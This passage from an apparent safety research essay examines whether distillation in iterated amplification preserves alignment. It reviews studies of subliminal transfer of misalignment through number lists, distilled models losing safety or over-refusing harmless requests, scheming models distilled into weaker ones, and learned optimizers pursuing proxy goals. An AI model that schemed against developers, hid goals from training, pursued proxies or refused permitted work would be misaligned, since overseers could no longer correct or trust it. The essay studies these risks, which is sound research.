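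L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on the text, N is the size of the student, K is the amount of text used in distillation, and the other letters except g are positive constants. The factor g gets larger as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues found that this effect depends on how well each model can learn, which depends only partly on its size. The formula predicted the losses to within about 1%.

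Ramesh and colleagues saw something similar, in that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and not with the 14-billion-parameter one.

In iterated amplification, the human makes the teacher stronger by asking more sub-questions. The capacity gap suggests that the more ability this adds, the more distillation loses. Developers might do better with many small rounds than with a few large ones, although more rounds also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If the student stays the same size while its teacher improves each round, each copy should be less exact than the last. Developers could use larger students, but they would lose some of the speed that distillation is meant to provide.

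A student larger than its teacher can predict better than the teacher after training on a moderate amount of text, but with more text its loss rises again until it equals the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues' explanation is that a large enough student can represent whatever the teacher does, and eventually matches it on every kind of input the text covers. This is the most encouraging result here for people who hope for exact copies, and it fits the result with photographs, where the student lost its advantage as it copied the teacher more closely. But equal loss on ordinary text doesn't prove that the two give the same answers, and the explanation doesn't cover inputs unlike that text.

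Busbridge and colleagues also looked at where small students fail, by comparing how confident each model was in its best guess for the next word. When a student of 198 million parameters was confident, its teacher was usually about as confident. The largest mismatch was in places where the teacher was very sure and the student wasn't. This looks a lot like ignorance, the sort of difference that Yudkowsky had been willing to accept in a copy. The result is an average over web text, so it can't rule out a few differences of another kind, but it is some evidence that most of the capacity gap is benign.

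### Whether refusals survive

Image labels and arithmetic have little to do with values. A better test is whether the student of a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses them. Developers deliberately add this behaviour for safety, and a student could lose it while keeping all its teacher's skill, though refusing isn't the same as having a good goal.

The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, provide a natural experiment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained them. R1 went through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts. The distilled models only learned to imitate about 800,000 samples of R1's output, and DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for them. Any caution they have must come from those samples or from the models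 DeepSeek started with.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same families. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the safety score was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled ones. The distilled models were also far too cautious when asked for a moral verdict on harmless everyday situations, refusing 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. Some behaviour improved. After being shown examples of how to protect private data, the distilled models leaked it in 5% of cases rather than 22%.

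This shows that a distilled model can reason better than a chat model and be less safe, but it is weaker evidence about how closely students copy their teachers, because Kini and colleagues didn't compare the students with R1. A student with a low score may have faithfully copied a weakness in R1. The chat models may also be the wrong baseline. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek built two of the students from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the chat versions. Those students may seem less safe partly because they never had the chat models' safety training, rather than losing it in distillation.

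Kini and colleagues also measured the KL divergence of a small distilled model from its chat baseline, and suggest using it as a warning sign. Across training methods, the models that diverged most tended to behave worst. But for the distilled model, the size of the divergence was a poor guide to which behaviour had changed. It was about 357 on prompts that test for toxic language, where distilled models were on average only slightly more toxic than the chat models (20% against 18%), and about 27 on the harmless moral questions, where the refusal rate rose sixtyfold. Long reasoning inflates these totals, since small differences at each word add up.

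Some of R1's habits seem to have passed to its students. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, on some borderline prompts, the first sentence of a student's reasoning largely determined whether it would refuse. The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects in a second student built from a different base model. Both students probably picked up this association from R1, though Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test R1 for it.

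Other work has deliberately tried to pass on safety by training students on a teacher's careful reasoning about harmful requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports a safety gap between such teachers and their students that didn't depend in any simple way on the teacher's size or capability. Similarly, *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that safety examples from larger teachers in the same family didn't consistently give two small students a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. So the capacity gap, or something like it, seems to apply to safe behaviour as well as to skill.

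Good demonstrations don't always produce a safe student. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, and the students learned from its safe refusals of about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. Although these examples showed the behaviour the researchers wanted, the training made the students less safe on a separate set of harmful prompts. This is the clearest of these cases in which imitating good answers made behaviour worse on other prompts. It doesn't suggest a hidden goal, though, because a student that had learned a shallow rule for when to refuse, and applied it badly to new prompts, would do the same.

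An inexact copy can also be better than an exact one. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers pushed a teacher so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Its students learned to be safer from it but did not start refusing harmless requests. A student with 100% fidelity would have turned down nearly all of those requests too, making it almost useless.

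## Traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its teacher's answers don't visibly contain. Hinton and colleagues' digit-reading student learned about threes without seeing one, but the probabilities it copied were obviously related to threes. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They found that a language model could start to like owls or give dangerous answers after training on lists of numbers.

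### Lists of numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment. The teacher is a language model with a hidden instruction such as "You love owls." Experimenters give it five numbers and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more, replying only with numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as the same model without the instruction and trains on the remaining lists. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

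Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, Scientific American reported. The same thing happened when the teachers wrote step-by-step reasoning. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, students trained on similar reasoning from aligned teachers didn't change in this way. The type of data alone therefore can't explain the result.

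How much of a trait passes to the student depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that had a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when training could change each weight matrix in only one direction (a "rank-1 adapter"). This may be surprising, because restricted training normally limits side effects. Penalising large weight changes and adding new lists also strengthened the transfer, but repeating old lists did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, which express the hidden preference more strongly. Their figures use the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so 87% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

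Cloud told IBM that transfer occurs only when teacher and student come from the same base model, which limits the settings developers need to worry about. Feng and colleagues later found weak transfer of number-based preferences between different base models.

### One small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. If teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, one small enough gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst not away from them.

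The reason takes only a few lines. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a derivation along these lines. Write θ₀ for the shared weights and δ for the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on some input x responds to each weight. Because δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A student that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, takes the step

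$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher.

For example, take a network with two weights, and suppose the teacher's change was in the direction (1, 2). On some meaningless input, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's change raises its output by 3 − 2 = 1. To raise its own output toward the teacher's, the student moves in the direction (3, −1). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap (dot product) between (3, −1) and (1, 2) is still positive, at 3 − 2 = 1.

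If the teacher got its trait from a single gradient step on some loss, the student's step can't increase that loss either, to a first approximation. The inputs affect only how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs. The argument fails if the teacher and student start from different weights, because most of the difference between their outputs then comes from the two networks being unrelated, and training the student to match the teacher's outputs doesn't move its weights along δ.

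### Thousands of steps

Real training takes many steps, but the theorem covers only one. Researchers have studied longer training in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to read digits using the first ten. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise, without seeing any digits or labels.

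Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 random seeds. The students read 55% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps and its effect accumulated. Removing the overlapping part from every step reduced accuracy to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

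That remedy requires knowing the trait in advance. Kitkana and Arora also tested "liminal training", which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually loosens this constraint. Earlier work found that this method suppressed transfer in small language models, but in their experiments it only delayed transfer, and accuracy still reached 49%.

Transfer stops if the teacher moves too far from the initialization it shares with the student. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), a teacher trained at a learning rate of 0.001 classified 96% of digits correctly, and its student classified 50% correctly. At a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher was still 95% accurate, but its student did no better than chance. A teacher trained for very long might therefore be a poor source of hidden traits, although the threshold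 comes from one small network and can't be assumed to hold for language models.

The three extra outputs are also unusually revealing to copy. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) mainly studies quantum models but includes ordinary networks for comparison. The teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on essentially none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. So a shared starting point makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee that much of the trait will transfer.

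### What carries a trait in a language model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that a single direction in the model's internal activity accounts for most of the transfer. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to this activity to change a model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues computed one by averaging the difference in activity between a model told to love cats and the same model given a neutral instruction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the trait reached the student. They also added the direction to a model with no instruction about cats, and its lists passed the trait on.

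Training gave the student a similar direction. Replacing the student's activity along that direction with the original model's removed more than half of the cat-loving behaviour. The vectors also helped predict which animal preferences would transfer. In one model, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change its stated preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals from lists of numbers either.

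This account also explains why the teacher and student must start from the same model. Adding a vector for "cat" changes which numbers a model chooses in ways specific to that model, and a student with the same internals can match the change most easily by acquiring the vector. A different model represents cats differently. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's own vectors made it worse at predicting number lists written by another model, Qwen.

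If Blank and colleagues are right, only fairly simple traits can pass through unrelated data. A liking for cats fits in one vector, but a detailed plan probably doesn't. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) complicates this a little, because a teacher with a specially trained vector made its students more likely to produce a particular phrase of several words. The transfer also worked when training could adjust all the weights and when it used plain gradient descent, whereas Blank and colleagues had found that language models needed restricted training and an optimizer that scales each weight's step separately. Blank and colleagues also say that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

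The evidence of a teacher's trait is concentrated in a few places in the text. In earlier work, Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the transfer to "divergence tokens", the words or parts of words where teachers with different traits would continue differently. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much more likely each token is under a biased instruction than under a neutral one. In answers from a malicious teacher, the five most affected tokens accounted for 71% of the total difference on average, compared with 67% for an owl-loving teacher.

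### When the student writes the text

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* that on-policy distillation is no safer than training on text the teacher wrote, even though the student writes its own training text and the teacher only scores it. They made teachers misaligned by training them on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. Students started from the original aligned model and learned from these teachers on harmless questions. For the two methods that used the teacher's text, another model filtered out any bad answers.

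The original Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the misaligned teachers did so 83% of the time. The rate was 58% for students trained on the teachers' answers, 72% for students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities on those answers, and 67% for students that wrote their own text and trained on the teachers' scores for it. With another model, filtering removed 15–20% of the student's own text but did not change the final rate, so the teacher's scores alone must have carried the trait.

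Askin and colleagues could then vary the teacher and the text separately. In one test with Qwen3-14B, the teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring. Its students were misaligned 53% of the time after training on its own text, and 52% of the time after training on text from a model that had learned to write bad sports summaries. With the sports model as the teacher, the rates were 13% on the medical model's text and 16% on its own. So the teacher largely determined which kinds of bad behaviour the student acquired, while the data affected how much of that behaviour it acquired. When the Llama students wrote answers to mathematics problems instead of general questions, their misalignment rate was only 25%, although they had about six times as many questions.

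Good behaviour also passed from teacher to student in this way. Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher and harmless questions, and all three methods reduced misalignment to near the original model's level. Misaligned teachers never had as complete an effect. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested students whose base models differed from their teachers'. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it reach a business goal, and another copy to avoid that risk. These two teachers answered science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that all the teachers had answered correctly. They then asked the students to make business decisions that involved a risk to people.

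A student built on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% of the time after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the rates were 52% and 28%. The teachers differed by 31 percentage points, so most of that gap passed to the students through correct answers to science questions. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and it was nearly absent in the Granite student. The students also did not differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests.

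These results don't fit well with the idea that hidden transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. One possible explanation is that prose carries more information about the teacher's traits than numbers do. A cautious model may write about chemistry slightly more carefully, and a student could learn that habit whatever its base model. Feng and colleagues describe a related case in which preferences passed between different models through answers to ordinary instructions, and people could often spot traces of the preference in the text. Tang and Yen found that their two teachers diverged at about 2% of tokens, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding these tokens from the training loss cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Excluding the same number of random tokens narrowed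 the gap little, if at all.

Other defences were less effective. Tang and Yen had different models rewrite the answers, but the students still differed depending on their original teacher. Later safety training on preferences between pairs of answers made students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those of an unmodified teacher.

### Recovering an unknown trait

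Most defences need to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose one that doesn't. Their method, STIFLE, has a single teacher write datasets for several different tasks. Developers train a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how its weights change. A hidden trait should contribute about equally to every change, whereas coding data and dialogue data need different skills. STIFLE therefore looks for the direction that is most consistent across the datasets:

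$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary around it. Suppose five changes have sizes 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 along the trait's direction, and 2, 9, 4, 7 and 8 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 6 compared with 1. But dividing each average by the variance of the changes in that direction gives 250 for the trait and about 0.9 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

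Developers can then exaggerate this direction in a model and see what changes. In experiments with animal preferences, exaggerating the direction led to mentions of the preferred animal in unrelated conversations. Egan and colleagues report that removing the direction suppressed the preference and left performance on the tasks almost intact.

The paper presents the method only as a way of screening models, because it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It can also fail if the trait is needed for the tasks or if some datasets transmit it much more strongly than others. The paper treats uneven transmission as fairly harmless, since the student wouldn't reliably inherit such a trait. That seems too optimistic, because a developer who trains on a mixture of data could still pass on a trait that only one part of the mixture carries.

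### Traits that distillation drops

Distillation can also fail to pass on some of the teacher's abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. The usual methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

Lee and colleagues' first experiment shows how much the student's starting weights matter. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. The distillation loss fell towards zero for both. Next, they trained each student on Korean text. The student that had started with the bilingual model's weights learned Korean quickly, while the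 other was about as slow as the English-only model. The students had produced nearly the same outputs after distillation but had very different hidden abilities, which the distillation loss did not reflect.

The result also held for ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model and distilled it into a network with random weights. That student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher did. They also tried starting the student as a copy of the teacher with noise added to its weights. More noise made the ability harder to recover, but distillation then took more computation. With the most robust setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

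Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* asks whether the same might work for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Developers would take a weak model that they are confident isn't scheming and train it to imitate a stronger one that might be. The main hope is that they can choose which of the stronger model's outputs to train on. Perhaps the stronger model could only become so capable by training on tasks where it often cheated for reward, and this led it to scheme. Developers can then collect examples of its work without cheating, filtering out any cheating they catch. If rewarded cheating was the only cause of the scheming, the student might not acquire it.

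A more speculative hope is that the student would predict how various possible schemers might act, without becoming one consistent schemer. Some of these schemers would follow less effective strategies, and developers might catch them.

Redwood Research describes several ways this could fail. The examples may contain sabotage too subtle for anyone to detect. Even if no single example is bad, the exact pattern of the teacher's outputs may carry so much information about the teacher that training recreates the same internal structure. Or training may tend to turn any capable, well-behaved-looking model into a schemer, which Redwood calls "basically hopeless". Overall, Redwood considers such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and says their effectiveness is hard to reason about.

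The post's central example is distilling what a model learned from reinforcement learning back into its original base model. This takes little compute, but the student then has the same starting weights as its teacher, which is the condition for traits to pass through unrelated data. A student with random weights would avoid this problem, but would have to learn everything again.

### The student in iterated amplification

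None of these experiments used an amplified system, so we can only infer what they imply for iterated amplification. Hidden transfer needs the teacher and student to share a starting point. Iterated amplification normally meets this condition because the student begins as M, or a close relative of M, and the teacher uses copies of M to answer sub-questions.

If M already has a bad trait and the student starts as M, the student has the trait without any transfer, and distillation would have to remove it. The experiment with Korean suggests that matching a teacher's outputs can leave a hidden ability in place, and the same may be true of a hidden goal. If the developers instead start the student from an earlier version of M that they trust, M's sub-answers could put the trait back because the two versions share starting weights, much as misaligned teachers did in the experiments by Askin and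 colleagues.

Distillation might also make temporary behaviour permanent. In the number experiments, the teacher was the student's own starting model plus an instruction, and the student kept the instruction's effect even without the instruction. In amplification, the human's guidance has the same role as the instruction, and the student may keep unintended side effects of that guidance.

The human may block some of this transfer. Few of M's word choices reach the student if M supplies facts about bus routes and the human writes the conclusion about the transit system, but most do if the human pastes in M's paragraphs. In *Imprinting*, rewriting by other models didn't reliably erase a teacher's influence, though a person who works out an answer afresh changes much more than someone who rephrases it. Developers could also lose this protection by using M to score the student's text, which they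 might want to do because the human can't supply probabilities. When Askin and colleagues had misaligned teachers score correct textbook solutions to math problems, the students still became misaligned 22% of the time.

The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If the human's influence makes the amplified system more careful than M alone, sharing a starting point with that system could help the student acquire the same care on questions the training never covered. Aligned teachers have repaired misaligned students, which is encouraging, but those students misbehaved openly. The repair may not work on a model that hides its goal during training.

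Starting each round from random weights, or from an unrelated base model, would mean that teacher and student no longer share a starting point. This wouldn't prevent all transfer of traits, as the Granite students show, and every round would need more compute. Redwood Research expects distilling what a model learned from reinforcement learning to take much less compute than repeating that training, but is unsure how much distillation would save on pretraining, which a student with random weights would also need.

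## How an imitator could come to contain its own optimizer

A distilled model could also end up with a goal its teacher never had, even if that teacher, the amplified system, is entirely trustworthy and passes on no hidden traits. Training has to fit the work of perhaps a thousand calls into one, and part of that work is planning, such as comparing several transit designs and picking the best. The student might reproduce the results from a large stock of learned rules, or it might learn to compare the options itself, which would require some internal standard for comparing them.

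### When learning to search pays off

Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety in the training tasks favours a learned optimizer. Training can spend its effort on tuning rules in advance, but it has to divide that effort among all the kinds of question the model will face. It can also build a search procedure, which the model then applies in full to each question. In their toy model, P is the total effort that training applies, measured in bits, where one bit rules out half of the remaining options. There are N kinds of question, each needing a completely different approach. The model's own search contributes x bits on each question, and building that search uses up f(x) of the training effort. The total for each kind of question is then

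$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a search that contributes 10 bits uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of question, tuned rules alone give 100 bits for each kind, and including the search gives 500/10 + 10 = 60, so training does better without it. With 100 kinds, rules alone give 10 bits for each kind, and including the search gives 500/100 + 10 = 15. Training does better with the search whenever N, the number of kinds of question, is greater than f(x)/x, which is 50 here.

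N is probably large for a student of Amp(M), which has to answer whatever sub-questions the human thinks of, on any subject. N is still far smaller than the number of questions, because questions about buses and questions about trains share most of their facts and methods. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many narrow systems instead of one general one to make learned optimizers less likely. Developers could do some of this in iterated amplification by training a separate student for each kind of sub-question, but the student that answers the original question would still have to be fairly general.

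Limited capacity may also favour search. Training tends to produce simple models, and a general procedure can be much shorter to describe than the behaviour it produces. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a program that solves any maze, so a strong enough bias towards simplicity might produce the maze solver even if training used only one maze. Likewise, a student has no room to memorize a thousand calls' worth of work for every question, but it may have room for a rule like "pick the design that scores best on these criteria". It may also have room for a shortened version of the human's way of splitting questions, which would be safer to learn.

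The teacher also includes a person, and people plan, so a model that predicts the person's answers has to represent planning somehow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model could reuse the same machinery for its own planning. Training an image classifier creates much less pressure to learn planning.

Distillation gives the student very little computation per question, which leaves little room for search. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalizing running time will lead training to work out good rules in advance, so that the model searches less when it runs. Gradient descent may also have trouble finding a search procedure, since most of the parts may have to be in place before any of them improves the answers. Iterated amplification might make this easier, because the questions get harder gradually and each student can start from a model that already handles the easier ones. Letting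 the student write notes before answering would also give it more room to search, although the overseer could then read the notes.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest building the search into the surrounding system, so that the model has less need for its own. The amplified system does this when the human splits a question and compares the sub-answers. But the distilled model must then answer the same question without that help.

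### Networks distilled from chess engines

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a plain network would have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Researchers have since tested this on networks that learned from chess engines, which search through many lines of play before each move.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15 billion examples and would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years of computation. They trained networks to predict the estimates and had each network play the move it rated highest. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It solved 95.4% of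 the chess puzzles it was tested on, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, which means Stockfish should score about 90% of the points against it. So one pass through a network can replace much of a search but not all of it, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't know whether larger networks would close the gap. They measured only how the network played, so it may have been searching internally or just using very good rules.

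*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's training resembles iterated amplification. A network proposes moves, a tree search uses the proposals to explore many lines of play, and developers train a network to match the search's results. The network in this experiment had learned from an earlier model's searches. Jenner and colleagues ran it without any outside search on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't.

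The researchers tested whether the network works out its follow-up move, the one it will play after the opponent replies. They took the network's internal activity for the square where that move would land and replaced it with activity from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The same replacement on most other squares had much less effect. A simple probe (a small model trained to read information out of a network's activity) predicted the follow-up move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

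This is good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose an alternative line. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though that seemed close to the limit.

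A network can also look ahead and then not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the Leela network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final layer chose another. In these puzzles, the network showed all the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the network away from safe play recovered the winning move in 71.7% of cases. The training answers don't explain the failure, because the search that the network was meant to match would have put almost all its weight on the winning move. The network's own estimate of who was winning also favoured the right move 97% of the time.

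Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. But Sandmann and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Results from these games don't show how often a student trained on written answers would learn to search.

### Searching for the right thing

None of this is evidence of a misaligned goal. As far as anyone has shown, the Leela network looks ahead for winning moves, as its teacher's search did. A model can search for the right thing, and a model that doesn't search can still behave badly because its rules are poor. The inner alignment worry applies only to a model that searches competently by the wrong standard. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search makes a coherent goal likely, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

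Sandmann and colleagues describe Leela's preference for safe play as a bias that overrides the look-ahead, not as a goal that the look-ahead serves, and it makes Leela miss wins. The preference does look a little like a wrong standard, since it usually agrees with the search and conflicts with it when the best move is a sacrifice. Someone could test inner alignment in chess by training a network only on positions where two goals lead to the same move, then seeing which goal it follows where they lead to different moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that networks like Leela's could be test beds for the risks of learned optimization, but these experiments didn't include such a test.

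The students of Stockfish show how part of a teacher's aim can be missing from the training answers. Stockfish distinguishes a forced checkmate in three moves from one in five, but Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning. The labels therefore didn't train the student to prefer the quicker win. In overwhelmingly strong positions it sometimes switched between winning plans, and it could end up drawing or even losing. This failure was benign, and the student's behavior was consistent with its labels. If a learned optimizer had been trained on the same labels, its standard for choosing between winning moves would have had to come from something other than those labels.

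### Proxies for the overseer's goal

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "proxy alignment" for cases where a learned optimizer pursues a stand-in that correlates with the intended goal in training. One of their examples is a robot whose objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it finds that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil in a potted plant.

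Suppose the amplified system judges transit designs by asking ten sub-questions on topics such as cost, noise and access, and the design with the shortest average journey time wins on nearly every training question. A student that searches for designs with short journey times will almost always reach the same verdict as the amplified system. If it later has to propose a design, it might close all the stops in districts that are slow to serve, because that would reduce the average journey time for the remaining passengers.

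Pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the real goal. A child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, and avoiding pain is a proxy for evolution's "goal" of spreading genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, a distilled model that must answer in a single call has little time to work out what would make a city better off, so it may give better answers by pursuing a proxy. Limiting computation therefore makes the model less likely to search at all, but makes any search it does learn more likely to optimize for a proxy.

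There are two other reasons to expect the model to learn a proxy goal. Many goals besides the intended one fit the training questions, and some of them are probably simpler. Gradient descent may also build a proxy first, because a proxy is useful as soon as the model can predict it, whereas the intended goal may also require the model to understand how the proxies relate to it.

A model with the wrong goal can give the right answers only because it isn't capable enough to do otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. Iterated amplification seems particularly exposed to this problem, because each round is supposed to make the model more capable and could correct the mistake that kept it useful.

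Training the student on the overseer's full written answers should help, because a student that searches only for short journeys would have trouble reproducing a page of reasons about noise and cost. But it could learn to write such a page without using those reasons to choose a journey, particularly if the reasons rarely change the choice.

### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimizer?

Since distillation removes so much computation, one might hope that it removes unwanted optimizers too. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, considered the extreme case and asked whether the smallest circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be an optimizer with its own goals. Christiano's intuition was that it can't, because an optimizer that makes good predictions to serve some further goal has to work out that it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could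 skip that step and just predict.

He couldn't prove this, partly because he had no precise definition of the optimizers he wanted to rule out. Such an optimizer might also be so scrambled, as if by encryption, that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller circuit. That possibility rules out most of the obvious proofs.

Commenting on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that the intuition doesn't cover proxies. People pursue tasty food and friendship partly because aiming directly at having descendants would take too much thought. The smallest circuit that left as many descendants as people do might pursue the same things, and would keep pursuing them in new surroundings. Christiano agreed, and said his argument plausibly applied only to optimizers that do well in training as a means to something else. He thought proxies were much more likely but much easier to deal with, since testing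 a model in a broad range of situations should reveal them. He also said he was somewhat more worried about unwanted optimizers, whether from distillation or from strange patterns of ideas in amplification, than about the overseer's own mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even Christiano's narrower claim can fail. Some tasks come with their own training data, such as labelling a picture given a set of labelled examples. With enough varied tasks of this kind, the fastest way to do them all may be to train a small model on the given data and then run it. Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task, so the smallest circuit for that task contains a learning procedure. A fast learning procedure doesn't necessarily find fast models. If it favours simple models instead, it may find one with its own goal on some task. The circuit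 will then output that model's answer, which makes it unsafe even though the circuit as a whole is aimed at doing the right thing.

The argument assumes that such a set of tasks exists and that the learning goes wrong on at least one of them. One commenter doubted the first assumption, because people use machine learning when they don't know how to write down the solution, and a circuit with the solution already wired in should be faster. Hubinger replied that wiring in every solution becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. For example, it seems hard to beat something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property of a circuit. The proof transfers a problem from a set of tasks to a single combined task, but gives no independent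 reason to think the problem exists.

Gradient descent doesn't select for the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because nearly all realistic training strongly favors simplicity, and mainly hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts. Even so, Hubinger's construction is a reason not to assume that a student is safe just because it is small and fast. Language models can already learn from examples in a prompt, so a distilled one may well do some learning internally.

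### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators

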